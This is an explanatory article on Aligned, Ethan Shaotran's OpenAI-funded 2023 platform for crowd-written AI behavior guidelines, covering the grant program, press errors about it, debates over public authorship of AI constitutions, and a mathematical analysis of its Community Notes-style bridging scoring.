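# Aligned: Ethan Shaotran's platform for publicly written AI behavior guidelines

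## Ethan Shaotran, Energize AI and the OpenAI grant

Aligned was a web platform on which members of the public wrote and rated rules for how AI models should behave. Ethan Shaotran, then an undergraduate at Harvard, built it in 2023 with colleagues at the startup Energize AI, using a $100,000 grant from OpenAI. A participant proposed a rule, an AI model refined the wording, and other participants rated the result. The team adapted an algorithm from Twitter's Community Notes to pick out the rules that people with differing views agreed on. *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the project, reported that 680 participants had produced 30 such rules, with 93% overall support.

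Aligned takes its name from *alignment*, which means making an AI system behave in line with human values and intentions. A *guideline* on the platform was a short rule for model behavior that one participant proposed and others rated. For example, a guideline might say when a chatbot should give medical advice, which was one of the questions OpenAI wanted the public to answer. The guidelines that passed the platform's tests for acceptance made up its *constitution*.

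In AI, "constitution" also has a more general use, for any written list of principles for a model. This use comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down a model's values in plain text and build them into the model in post-training, the stage after its initial training on huge amounts of data. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on drafting such documents with citizens' help, lists the hard parts as who contributes, who decides which norms go in, and how democratic the procedure has to be. Aligned was an early attempt to address these problems. It dealt with writing the document, not with whether any company would train a model on it.

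### OpenAI's grant program

The grant came from Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that OpenAI's nonprofit organization launched on May 25, 2023. The announcement, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would try out democratic ways of deciding, within the limits of the law, "what rules AI systems should follow". It listed eight sample questions, including how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, whether it should stay neutral about the views of public figures, and what mix of people an image model should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own. OpenAI limited the program to model behavior because it could change a model to follow a recommended policy and compare the two versions in a test.

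OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide on an outcome transparently. It added in footnotes that, for some questions, a representative group might need extra members from a minority with a particular stake in the answer, or experts such as teachers and psychologists if the question was about children. OpenAI said good deliberation helps people understand one another's arguments and reconsider their own views. It can succeed by producing more consensus or by helping people better understand why they disagree. The decision could take almost any form, from a majority vote to a jury of randomly chosen citizens.

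OpenAI named several projects that had inspired it, including Wikipedia, the opinion-gathering tool pol.is and Community Notes. OpenAI had therefore already pointed to the mechanism at the center of Aligned.

OpenAI required each winning team to build a prototype, run it with at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20, 2023 and release its code under an open-source license. It did not commit to acting on the results, "at least for now", and told applicants that it cared less about their answers than about better methods of reaching them. It also said the effort was meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Its review criteria included defenses against trolls and fake accounts, and ways for small groups to influence the matters they cared about most. OpenAI also wanted processes that could run online at scale, and accepted that this might sacrifice some of the benefits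 of meeting in person.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance picked ten, including Shaotran's team, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Among the other teams, Rappler, the Philippine news organization headed by the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, linked online consultations with offline ones. Generative Social Choice, whose members included the Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, used language models to condense many free-text opinions into a few statements, with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation. Deliberation at Scale put people into small video calls with an AI facilitator. OpenAI (2023) described Aligned's approach as "live, large-scale participation and a 'community notes' algorithm" in the repository where it collected the ten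 teams' code.

The teams presented their work at OpenAI in September 2023 to the program's advisers, OpenAI staff and outside AI researchers. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the web page for this demo day, lists Shaotran and two colleagues, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones, among the speakers. At the event, one grantee sorted the projects into three groups: collecting cases for a model to learn from, getting the right people to take part, and aggregation, which means turning many opinions into one decision.

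Aligned spanned the second and third. According to an attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, the team began its talk by asking how to get input from around the world and how to form a consensus from it. The notes also mention the obvious alternative, a shared Google Doc, and the objection that it would be too messy. The team's stated principles were that the platform should be simple, scalable and transparent. It wanted a constitution that both people and machines could read.

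OpenAI also asked each team for a "process card", a structured description of its method, and for reports on individual pilot runs. At the demo day, Aviv Ovadya, the program adviser who devised the cards, explained that an AI company needs to know a process's inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria before it can tell where the process might fit in its own decision-making. He said the cards would also let one team adopt part of another's process.

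On January 16, 2024, OpenAI published the teams' code and the lessons it had drawn. Many teams had found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next, which makes it unclear how long a publicly written rule stays valid. Some teams had also found that the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of AI model behavior in general. This is a concern for any online process, including Aligned.

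In the same summary, OpenAI named Energize AI as one of three teams whose processes looked for proposals with strong support across polarized groups. The supporting figure it gave, over 72% support for every guideline among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, comes from Collective Dialogues, one of the other two teams, so it is not evidence about Aligned.

### Shaotran's career

Shaotran grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and began designing iPhone apps in middle school, he said in Business Insider's *I'm a Harvard senior who balances college and my OpenAI-backed startup* (2024). He studied computer science at Harvard. According to IQ.wiki's *Ethan Shaotran*, his earlier work included a 2018 book on predicting stock prices with deep learning and a 2021 conference paper on gesture learning for self-driving cars.

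OpenAI lists Shaotran, Pesok and Jones as the Aligned team. The paper they posted on November 15, 2023, has a fourth author, Emi Liu.

Shaotran is better described as the founder of Energize AI than as a co-founder, though the evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because much of it comes from Shaotran himself. Business Insider introduced him as a "startup founder" in an essay it wrote from a conversation with him. The Almanac, a local newspaper in Silicon Valley, reported in February 2025 that he had founded the company, citing his own bio. None of the coverage names a co-founder, and OpenAI lists Pesok and Jones as team members.

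The Almanac also cited a LinkedIn post in which he said he took a break from Harvard in 2024 to start his company. Energize AI must have been founded earlier, since it was already working on OpenAI's grant in 2023.

In 2024 the company turned to Spark, an AI assistant for scheduling and email. According to IQ.wiki, Spark was first shown on March 17, 2024, two months after OpenAI published the results of the grant program. In the demonstration, it arranged a meeting inside a Gmail thread, created the Zoom call and accounted for time zones. By September Shaotran was working on Spark alone. In a Business Insider essay that does not mention Aligned, he said he worked about 85 hours a week on top of four or five classes, had a few paying customers, and hoped to bring in three large companies next.

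Shaotran left Harvard during his senior year to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) under Elon Musk. President Donald Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, with the stated purpose of modernizing the federal government's technology and software. On February 2, WIRED identified Shaotran as one of six young engineers working with Musk there. A few months earlier, he had taken part in a hackathon at Musk's AI company, xAI, where his team used the chatbot Grok to predict how his followers on X would answer a hypothetical question.

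He confirmed the move on May 1, 2025, in a Fox News interview with Musk and other members of the DOGE team. Burg and Worcester (2025) quoted him in *DOGE Team Member Details Backlash After Leaving Harvard to Work for Agency* as saying that he had dropped out "to serve my country". He thought the work would have far more impact than anything he could learn in a computer science classroom. Some critics contrasted the job with the Aligned paper's call for public oversight of AI.

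### Which product won the grant, and when

DOGE made Shaotran a public figure, and many readers first heard of the OpenAI grant through articles about him. Several of those articles, and the earlier Business Insider essay, get the details wrong.

OpenAI's own repository lists the grant under Aligned, as does the trade press article *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say*, published by Maginative. Business Insider mistakenly named a different product, writing that "Spark received a $100,000 grant from OpenAI last year." The following May, *DOGE member Ethan Shaotran admits Harvard alma mater ‘hates me’* (General, 2025) made a similar mistake, describing Energize AI itself as a scheduling assistant that had won the money.

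The program's terms also suggest that the grant was for Aligned rather than Spark. OpenAI was funding experiments in public rule-making with at least 500 participants, and a calendar assistant would not have qualified. Business Insider said it had verified the grant, but presumably it confirmed only that Shaotran's company had received the money and did not check which product it was for. He was selling Spark by then, so the confusion is understandable.

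The second mistake is the date of the grant. The Daily Dot's *He’s working on Elon Musk’s ‘plutocratic coup.’*, from February 2025, says Energize AI won it in January 2024. *One Of The 20-Somethings Running The Government* (Burke, 2025), a post for the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, says OpenAI announced the grants that month, and IQ.wiki also gives 2024.

January 2024 is when OpenAI published the results. The award must fall between June 24, 2023, when applications closed, and the demo day that September. OpenAI had planned to notify the winners on July 14, and someone at the company created the repository for the program on July 20. July 2023 is therefore the likeliest month, although a planned date does not prove that OpenAI kept to it. (Business Insider, wrong about the product, had the year right. The Daily Dot managed the reverse.)

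Energize AI's entry in the competition almost certainly came before the Aligned paper, though the Daily Dot also reported that the company had adapted the entry from the paper. The paper came out in November, nearly five months after the application deadline, and gives results from running the platform. Shaotran and his colleagues may well have had an earlier draft, but the version they posted describes what they had built and tested by then.

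Burke also claimed that OpenAI had paid Shaotran to write a white paper on AI regulation that would suit the company's interests. The terms of the grant do not fit that description. OpenAI asked for a working prototype, a trial with members of the public and open code, and the subject was how models should behave, not how governments should regulate AI companies. Burke's underlying worry, that a company was choosing and funding the people who would design public control over its own products, does not depend on that claim.

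## The case for public authorship and the objections to it

### The authors' argument

Shaotran and his colleagues based their case for public authorship on how general the technology is. In a passage quoted by The Daily Dot, they wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do, "must be aligned with the values, interests, and intents of the general populace". A tax program mostly affects its users, but a general assistant that handles medical questions, schoolwork and political arguments affects nearly everyone, including people who never open it. If people should have a say in the rules that affect them, nearly everyone should have a say in the rules for such an assistant.

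AI labs had already asked outsiders for input, but Shaotran and colleagues objected that they often did so "behind closed doors". The public cannot tell whom a lab consulted, what those people said or how much of it the lab discarded, so it has to take even a good set of rules on trust. Lawfare, a law and security publication, has similarly complained that companies draft their AI constitutions in private and enforce them without third-party oversight, although the public can read the finished documents.

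As a remedy, Aligned proposes a "constitutional committee" made up of the public, working in the open, whose output any lab could use. It invites other labs to "plug and play". Sharing the committee matters because if each company ran its own panel, each could pick one that suited it.

The authors also wanted to extend the process to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI, which funded them, shared this ambition and described its grants as a step toward democratic oversight of AGI and eventually superintelligence. A more powerful system affects more people, which strengthens the public's claim to a say in how it behaves. But extending the process to superintelligence also depends more heavily on the assumption that the model will do what the document tells it to, and a better way of writing the document does not help ensure that.

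The team's objection to using a shared Google Doc, that it would get too messy, has some merit. In an open document anyone can overwrite anyone else, the most persistent editor tends to win, and nobody can see how many people agree with a given line. Wikipedia copes with this, but it relies on years of accumulated rules and many volunteer administrators. Aligned separated writing from judging, and its AI model reworded proposals to avoid partisan language. Raters only had to read a short text, so even a thousandth participant added information without making the process much messier. The team's principles of simplicity and scale came from this design. Their other principle, transparency, meant that outsiders could inspect both the constitution and the code.

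### The comparison with the US Constitution

The Aligned paper compares its project to the founding of the United States. It says that in 1776 the country convened a "constitution committee" to write a document to guide the nation.

The date is wrong for the current Constitution, which a convention in Philadelphia wrote in 1787, but it fits some earlier documents better. New Hampshire wrote the first state constitution on January 5, 1776, according to Reader Supported News' *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*. A committee of Congress began drafting the Articles of Confederation that June. Congress finished them in 1777, and Fortune (2026) counts them as the country's first constitution. If the date refers to the Articles, the year is right, but they are an awkward precedent because they left the national government so weak that the country replaced them in 1789.

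The date is a small matter. It is more useful to ask what the 1787 convention had that Aligned lacked.

State legislatures chose the delegates to represent their states, whereas Aligned's participants spoke for themselves. A random sample can partly substitute for elected delegates, but only if it resembles the population.

The delegates also argued over the text. James Madison's Virginia Plan would have given large states more votes in the Senate, and the small states fought it until the convention changed the text. Aligned had no obvious counterpart to this debate. In the attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, the process goes straight from AI-refined wording to the scoring algorithm. Participants could mark a guideline down or propose a rival, but the notes include no stage at which they could persuade each other or bargain.

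Ratification is the closest match, because a guideline needed the approval of people other than its author. But the author and the approvers all came from the same pool of participants. The attendee wrote down the complaint "I did not vote for these principles!" and a question about whether a different AI model would have produced different results. The recorded answer was that everything was open source. This helps with the question about the model, since anyone can inspect the code and try another one, but it doesn't address the complaint about voting.

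As for binding force, Aligned had none. A lab that can plug in can also unplug.

There is a further problem with the comparison, and I think it is the most interesting one.

The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention drafted in secret, as the AI labs do. The Constitution drew its authority from the state conventions that later ratified it, which had the power to reject it. By this precedent, giving the public a binding vote matters more than opening up the drafting.

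The law paper *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes a related argument that the AI constitution of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has no tie to a political community and did not come out of a democratic founding. The 680 people who used Aligned were not a political community either. But no founding body starts with a full mandate. The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention had instructions only to revise the Articles of Confederation. Aligned can reasonably continue as an experiment without a mandate, but its output should not be treated as authoritative.

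### Consensus and disagreement

Aligned looked for guidelines that people with differing views all liked. One objection is that this excludes the questions on which people disagree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that participants in a separate public exercise, run by Anthropic and its partners, fell into two groups that strongly disagreed on whether AI "should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". A process that keeps only common ground would omit that question, and a reader of the resulting constitution could not tell whether people had disagreed about it or never raised it.

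OpenAI acknowledged this tension in its summary of the grant program and cited Generative Social Choice as an example of a team trying to balance the two aims. That team's guarantee of fair representation rests on a standard called *justified representation*. Roughly, when a list of *k* statements represents *n* people, any group of at least *n/k* people deserves one of the statements. The list fails if such a group dislikes everything on it but would have united behind some other statement. With five statements, a group needs at least a fifth of the population to qualify.

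The uniting statement is hard to find because it could be any text, including one that nobody has written yet. The team used a language model to search for such statements and to predict how each person would rate them, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves that if predicted ratings can be off by *β* levels and the statements found can fall *δ* levels short, the guarantee loosens by 2*β* + *δ* levels.

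*Generative Social Choice* (2023) reports a test on abortion in which three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. A search for consensus would probably have dropped all four.

The best reply on Aligned's behalf is that a chatbot has to respond somehow to a question about abortion, and it can't follow five conflicting statements, however well they describe public opinion. There is also a principled case for consensus. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. A guideline that appeals to only one camp fails that test, even if the camp is a majority. Requiring broad agreement can therefore protect a minority from other people's rules, though it does not help the minority get its own adopted.

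*Living constitutions*, by Stine Lyngsø Beltoft and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark, offers a way to keep both the rule and the disagreement. They start from Habermas too, but propose giving every provision in an AI constitution one of three labels:

- **Settled:** deliberation has converged, and nobody has a material objection.
- **Contested:** good-faith disagreement persists. The document gives a primary wording and one or more minority wordings, with a record of who supported each and why.
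- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

Whoever proposes the label "contested" must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a constituency rather than a few scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. These requirements are meant to keep people from using the label to avoid hard decisions. The same body drafts both the primary and minority wordings, since an opponent might draft the minority wording badly. A developer could then have the model present several views, use the primary wording as a default, or leave the decision to a human.

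The paper compares a record of the losing side to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. The record also makes capture easier to spot. If one group is in the minority in version after version, something may be wrong with the process.

Aligned could not simply have added these labels, because ratings can show that people disagree but not whether they would still disagree after hearing each other out. Finding that out requires deliberation, which is slow. When Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review at the end of a run, even with no bad actors. Aligned avoids that bottleneck by using quick ratings.

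The simulation also bears on trust. When developers had half the committee seats, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions, and when developers had three-quarters, it held up almost regardless of what the citizens did. But the simulation assumed that all the developers were honest, which is a large assumption in a debate that began with distrust of the labs. The authors also concede that the safer committee, the one with more developers, leaves citizens with less power.

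### Public opinion and expertise

Popular rules can also be bad. People of every political persuasion might approve of a guideline that a chatbot should never discuss drug doses, because it sounds cautious. But a poison-control nurse might point out that it would stop someone from learning that they had just taken a dangerous amount. Agreement across groups doesn't prevent such errors, because all the groups can make the same mistake.

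One response is to divide the work between the public and experts. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets the objectives and experts work out which rules would achieve them. The Collective Dialogues team, another OpenAI grantee, had experts refine what the public produced. OpenAI reported that the public still considered a process with such steps legitimate. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would instead train the public. Members of a citizens' council would get a three-month briefing on AI, then choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by labs, research groups and petitioners, rather than draft their own.

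All of these give up some of what Aligned was for, since someone has to choose the experts or write the briefing. But the objection is serious for technical questions, and the demo-day notes on Aligned don't mention expert review.

This objection has less force if a constitution can stay general. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and it detected harm better than a model trained on human ratings. Laypeople can write principles that general, though nobody can easily predict what a model will do with one. There is also some direct evidence that public authorship need not make a model worse. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a publicly written constitution, and it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own.

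### Input without power

Aligned's design can do least about the objection that a company gives up nothing by inviting public input it can ignore. Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, a newsletter essay from November 2023, makes this case against the whole OpenAI program. It describes the program as a "thin patina of legitimacy", a non-binding process limited to awkward questions that OpenAI would rather not answer itself and that do not threaten its profits.

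The essay's deeper disagreement is about what democracy is. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, TIME reporter Billy Perrigo quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling him that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". According to the essay, people often have no settled preferences about complicated policies. They work out their interests through unions, parties and other groups, which then fight for them. The essay's model was the Hollywood actors' union, which had just won limits on studios' use of AI replicas by going on strike. Aligned had individuals rate sentences, with no organized group that could strike.

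OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not binding, and it warned of "participation washing", the use of public consultation as decoration. In January 2024 a VentureBeat reporter wondered whether the effort was more than a PR stunt. In the same article, the reporter asked Tyna Eloundou, an OpenAI researcher on the project, how hard its goals would be to reach, and she conceded that many would call them a "moonshot". Her answer did not address whether the public would have any power.

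A better defense is that a company should test a process before binding itself to it. A published constitution also gives outsiders something to measure a lab against, which a private consultation does not. These points justify a non-binding trial, but not a permanently non-binding system. When OpenAI later gathered public views on its own rules, it decided for itself which changes to adopt, defer or set aside.

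*Living constitutions* borrows a useful test from Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from staged consultation, through advice that officials may ignore, to real control. The paper argues that advice has its uses but that designers should state which rung they are on. Aligned was on the advisory rung, though its talk of a constitutional committee suggested a higher one. *We need to democratize AI*, by Landemore and Tasioulas, called for more public control, through citizens' assemblies that would hold AI companies accountable. Hélène Landemore was also an adviser to OpenAI's program.

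### The Daily Dot's criticism

In February 2025, after Shaotran's work for DOGE became public, The Daily Dot contrasted that work with his paper. It noted that he had called for public oversight of AI and invoked the Constitution, but was now working for Musk in an effort that critics accused of trampling the separation of powers. The article also quoted David Gerard, an author and AI skeptic, who called alignment "an imaginary field" of amateur philosophers telling each other scary stories about *The Terminator*.

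The contrast with DOGE reflects on Shaotran, but it doesn't strengthen or weaken the case he made in 2023, even if he abandoned his principles in 2025 or never held them firmly. His conduct would matter if people had to trust him personally to run the platform fairly, which is one reason to want open code and an independent operator.

Gerard's dismissal of the field addresses only part of the argument. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can reject the paper's last step, but companies still decide whether their chatbots give medical advice, and the question of who should write those rules remains.

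Gerard also said he saw no evidence that Shaotran understood "the hard bits of human governance". The remark proves little as a comment on a student's experience, but it is a valid criticism of Aligned's design. The platform had a method for finding agreement but no way to settle disputes that remained after the ratings or to make a company obey the result.

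## How Aligned scores agreement across groups

To give an invented example, a participant on Aligned could have proposed the guideline "Stop lecturing people who ask about guns." The AI model might have reworded it as "When a user asks about firearms, give factual information without moral commentary." Other participants would then have marked the new wording as helpful or not.

The rewording affects what people are voting on. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Birdwatch*, the paper behind Community Notes, that readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because its tone seems combative. Neutral wording helps raters judge the substance, but it can also hide it. Someone who would have rejected the blunt sentence about guns might approve the polite one without noticing that it also rules out a safety warning.

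### Bridging-based ranking

Aligned chose guidelines using *bridging-based ranking*, which scores items by their approval across groups that usually disagree. With a simple vote count, a political camp that made up 80% of participants could have filled the constitution by itself. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) illustrates the method with a social media feed. A feed that ranks by engagement shows people the posts that similar users liked, while a bridging feed puts the post that both parties liked at the top and the most divisive one at the bottom.

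Community Notes is the best-known example. X users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. When Twitter started the system as Birdwatch in 2021, a note simply needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful".

Twitter's researchers then built a model that infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and compared the two methods in a survey of Twitter users. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the new model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% less likely for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats rated the new model's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than the simpler methods' choices, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. This is good evidence that the method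 can find fact-checks that appeal to both parties, because the survey asked people their party and the model never used that information.

### The model

The scoring notebook that Energize AI (2023) published, dated October 13, adapts the Community Notes model. It records a "helpful" rating as 1 and any other rating as 0, and it predicts each one with a sum:

predicted rating = *μ* + *u* + *i* + *f* × *g*

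Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *u* is the rater's leniency. The rater's factor, *f*, and the guideline's factor, *g*, are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The *guideline intercept*, *i*, is the part of a guideline's approval that remains after accounting for the baseline, the raters' leniency and their viewpoints.

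The program gives similar factors to people who rate alike, without any input about who is on the left or the right, so the scale reflects whatever divide best explains the ratings. The notebook can download participants' demographic data, but only after the scoring, which does not use it.

To find the values, the program adjusts them in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The code weights each penalty by the number of ratings, so the loss works out to the average, over all ratings, of

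(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + *u*² + *i*²) + 0.03 × (|*f*| + |*g*|)

The first part is the prediction error. The other two are penalties that discourage large values, and the penalty on factors is mostly the lighter one. This difference makes the method favor agreement across groups. Suppose *μ* is 0.4, and five people of average leniency, all with factor +1, approve a guideline. The model can attribute the remaining 0.6 of approval to the guideline itself, by raising *i*, or to the viewpoint the five people share, by raising *g*. Both fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties decide between them. Raising *i* adds to the loss at a rate of 0.30 × *i*, while raising *g* adds at a constant 0.03. Raising the intercept *i* therefore adds less to the loss only until it reaches 0.10. The factor *g* takes nearly all the rest, about 0.49.

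If someone with a factor of −1 replaces one of the five and also approves, a shared viewpoint can no longer explain the approvals, and the best-fitting intercept jumps to about 0.50. If that person disapproves, the intercept is about 0.09.

Energize AI changed one detail of the Community Notes model. Community Notes squares both the intercepts and the factors in its penalty, whereas Aligned squares the intercepts but uses the absolute value of the factors. A factor smaller than 0.2 is therefore penalized more than an intercept of the same size, and a larger one is penalized less. As a result, the factors tend to reflect big differences of viewpoint but not slight ones.

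### The acceptance rules

A guideline enters the constitution if its intercept is above 0.375, it has at least five ratings, and its *raw support*, the share of raters who marked it helpful, is at least 80%.

Suppose 80% of raters in a pool have factor +1 and 20% have factor −1. All have average leniency, and *μ* is again 0.4. The intercepts and factors below were chosen for easy arithmetic, not fitted to data.

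| | Guideline P | Guideline Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Factor | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Predicted rating from the majority | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Predicted rating from the minority | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Raw support | 88% | 80% |
| Result | accepted | rejected |

Everyone in the majority likes Q and nobody in the minority does. Q just reaches 80% support, so a simple vote count with that threshold would accept it, but its intercept is far too low for Aligned to do so.

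For each accepted guideline, the notebook also calculates a consensus score from the raw support, *s*, and the intercept:

score = (1.1 − *s*) × *i* + *s* − 0.1

P scores 0.22 × 0.45 + 0.78, or about 0.88. This number is not the share of any group, though it looks like a percentage. With an intercept of 0, the score would equal P's raw support, 0.78, and with an intercept of 1, it would be 1. Every accepted guideline scores above 0.81. Raw support affects the score more than the intercept does: adding 0.1 to P's support raises its score by 0.055, while adding 0.1 to its intercept raises it by only 0.022. Agreement across viewpoints helps determine which guidelines are accepted, but their ranking afterward depends mostly on raw support.

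### Five ratings

Five ratings give only a rough estimate of support. If four out of five people approve of a guideline, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true level of support, runs from about 38% to 96%. If 40 out of 50 approve, it runs from about 67% to 89%.

The result also depends on who the five voters are. If they were drawn at random from the pool above, there would be a one-in-three chance that none came from the minority, and the guideline would then fail even if the minority would have strongly supported it. If one minority member were included, that person's vote would raise the intercept from 0.09 to 0.50 and decide the outcome.

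Aligned's loss does not correct for this. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that in Community Notes the penalty on a note stays fixed as its ratings accumulate, so the model pulls a note with few ratings more strongly toward zero. In Aligned, the penalty grows with the number of ratings, so it shrinks a guideline's intercept by the same 13% whether the guideline has five ratings or five hundred.

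A new guideline could also pass or fail by luck until later runs corrected the result. In the saved run, the fitting started from stored values and stopped after 100 steps, the fewest the code allows. That is harmless if the stored values were already close to the best fit. But the code gives a guideline with no stored values a random intercept between 0 and 1, and the intercept moves slowly if the guideline has few ratings, because the loss averages over everyone's ratings. For a guideline with 5 of 5,000 ratings, 100 steps would close only about 2% of the gap between its random start and its proper value. The saved output does not show whether any guideline passed or failed this way.

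### The intercept is relative

Suppose every participant approved of every guideline. The constitution should then presumably contain all of them. Under Aligned's rules, it would contain none.

Every rating is 1, so there is no disagreement for the factors to explain, and the best fit sets them to zero. (A nonzero factor would add more penalty than it removed in error.) Each rating then contributes

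(1 − *μ* − *u* − *i*)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + *u*² + *i*²)

The three terms are interchangeable, so they are equal at the minimum. If *x* is their common value, the expression becomes (1 − 3*x*)² + 0.45*x*². Setting its derivative to zero gives 18.9*x* = 6, so *x* is about 0.317. Every guideline has 100% support and an intercept below 0.375.

A similar calculation shows what a guideline needs in general. Let *b* be the average rating that the model would predict from a guideline's raters if its intercept were zero. At the exact minimum of the loss,

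*i* = (*s* − *b*) / 1.15

The intercept exceeds 0.375 only if raw support exceeds *b* by more than 0.43. Once *b* reaches 0.57, even unanimous approval is not enough. The 80% rule matters only if *b* is below about 0.37, because above that the intercept test is stricter.

Whether a guideline passes therefore depends partly on what else people have proposed. Many terrible proposals would lower the baseline and help decent ones pass, while many excellent ones would raise it. This makes sense for X, which wants to display only the notes that stand out, but it is odd for a constitution, since people may well agree on a great many rules. The 2023 trial still produced 30 accepted guidelines, though the scoring could have kept out some that nearly everyone liked.

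### Who counts as neutral

The same votes can also support different verdicts. Suppose the scale in the guideline Q example is shifted so that the majority has factor 0 and the minority −2, while Q's factor stays at 0.50 and its intercept rises to 0.60. The majority's predicted rating is then 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.00, and the minority's is 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.00. Both predictions are the same as before, but Q now passes.

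The ratings can't determine which version is right. The intercept is supposed to measure approval apart from viewpoint, and that depends on which viewpoint counts as zero. In *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove that no method using only ratings can avoid this choice. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the squared penalties in the Community Notes model put zero partway between the truly neutral position and the average rater's. In their simulations, zero also shifted toward the average rater's position when raters could answer only "helpful" or "not helpful", as on Aligned.

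That result does not carry over exactly, because Aligned penalizes the absolute size of the factors. The sum of absolute distances is smallest when measured from the median, so the penalty on raters' factors should pull the zero point toward the median rater, counting each person once for every rating they gave. In a pool with an 80% majority, that rater belongs to the majority. The penalty on intercepts can pull the other way, since an intercept of 0.60 is penalized much more heavily than one of 0.10, and the outcome depends on the whole set of guidelines. Still, when one group makes up most of the participants, its opinions can start to look like common ground.

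### More than one divide

Aligned's notebook sets the number of factors to one, as Community Notes does. Wojcik and colleagues used one factor because their dataset was small and a second factor reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Shaotran could have defended the choice in the same way, since Aligned had 680 participants.

With far more data, one factor is too few. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. On a smaller, later set of ratings, adding this second factor cut the model's error on unseen ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third barely helped. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly split left from right, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second factor and 11.7% of those most divisive.

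The second factor would not by itself make those notes pass, since their intercepts were low in both versions of the model. But a single scale loses information about who objected, which could work against a minority on Aligned. For example, 90% of people might approve a guideline that a religious group making up the other 10% unanimously rejects. If the group's objection does not line up with the main divide, the model treats it as scattered dissent. With a baseline of 0.4, the guideline gets an intercept of 0.43 and passes.

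In *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, the attendee asked whether the method made any adjustment for minorities or went "just simple by numbers". The published code makes no such adjustment. It weights every rating equally, so the people who rate the most guidelines have the most influence on the scale.

### Community Notes and group-aware consensus

Aligned's thresholds resemble those of Community Notes, which originally required an intercept of at least 0.40 and five ratings, though the intercept thresholds aren't directly comparable because the penalties differ. Community Notes also labeled notes with intercepts at or below −0.08 "not helpful" and left the rest pending more ratings, while Aligned's code either accepts a guideline or leaves it out.

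Community Notes ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, fitted the model once, and then dropped people whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people whose own notes did badly. These filters removed roughly half the ratings before the final fit. Aligned's notebook has no such filters, so it keeps dissenters' ratings but is easier for trolls to disrupt. X has since added a rule that a note's factor must be smaller than 0.5, which directly limits divisiveness. Aligned instead requires 80% support, which Q met.

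Outsiders can check X's results more easily than Aligned's. X publishes its code and releases all notes, ratings and contributor data daily. Energize AI also published its code, but the notebook fetches the ratings from the company's server with a key that the public copy leaves out, so outsiders can't rerun it without access to the data.

*Group-aware consensus* does not use the intercept. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on the publicly written constitution for Claude, describes the method in *Community Models*. Members of a community propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. The software sorts voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns and keeps only the principles with high support in every group.

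In the worked example, P has 80% support in its less enthusiastic group and Q has none, so Q fails wherever the scale's zero is set. If everyone approved of everything, every principle would pass. Gamba and colleagues likewise suggest requiring high approval from both sides, because the scores of notes that meet this test barely depend on who counts as neutral.

The method has its own drawbacks. Someone has to decide how many groups there are and where to divide them. Wojcik and colleagues avoided this by using a continuous scale. Every group gets a veto, however small, but people who are too few or too scattered to form a group don't. Measuring support separately in each group also takes more than five ratings.

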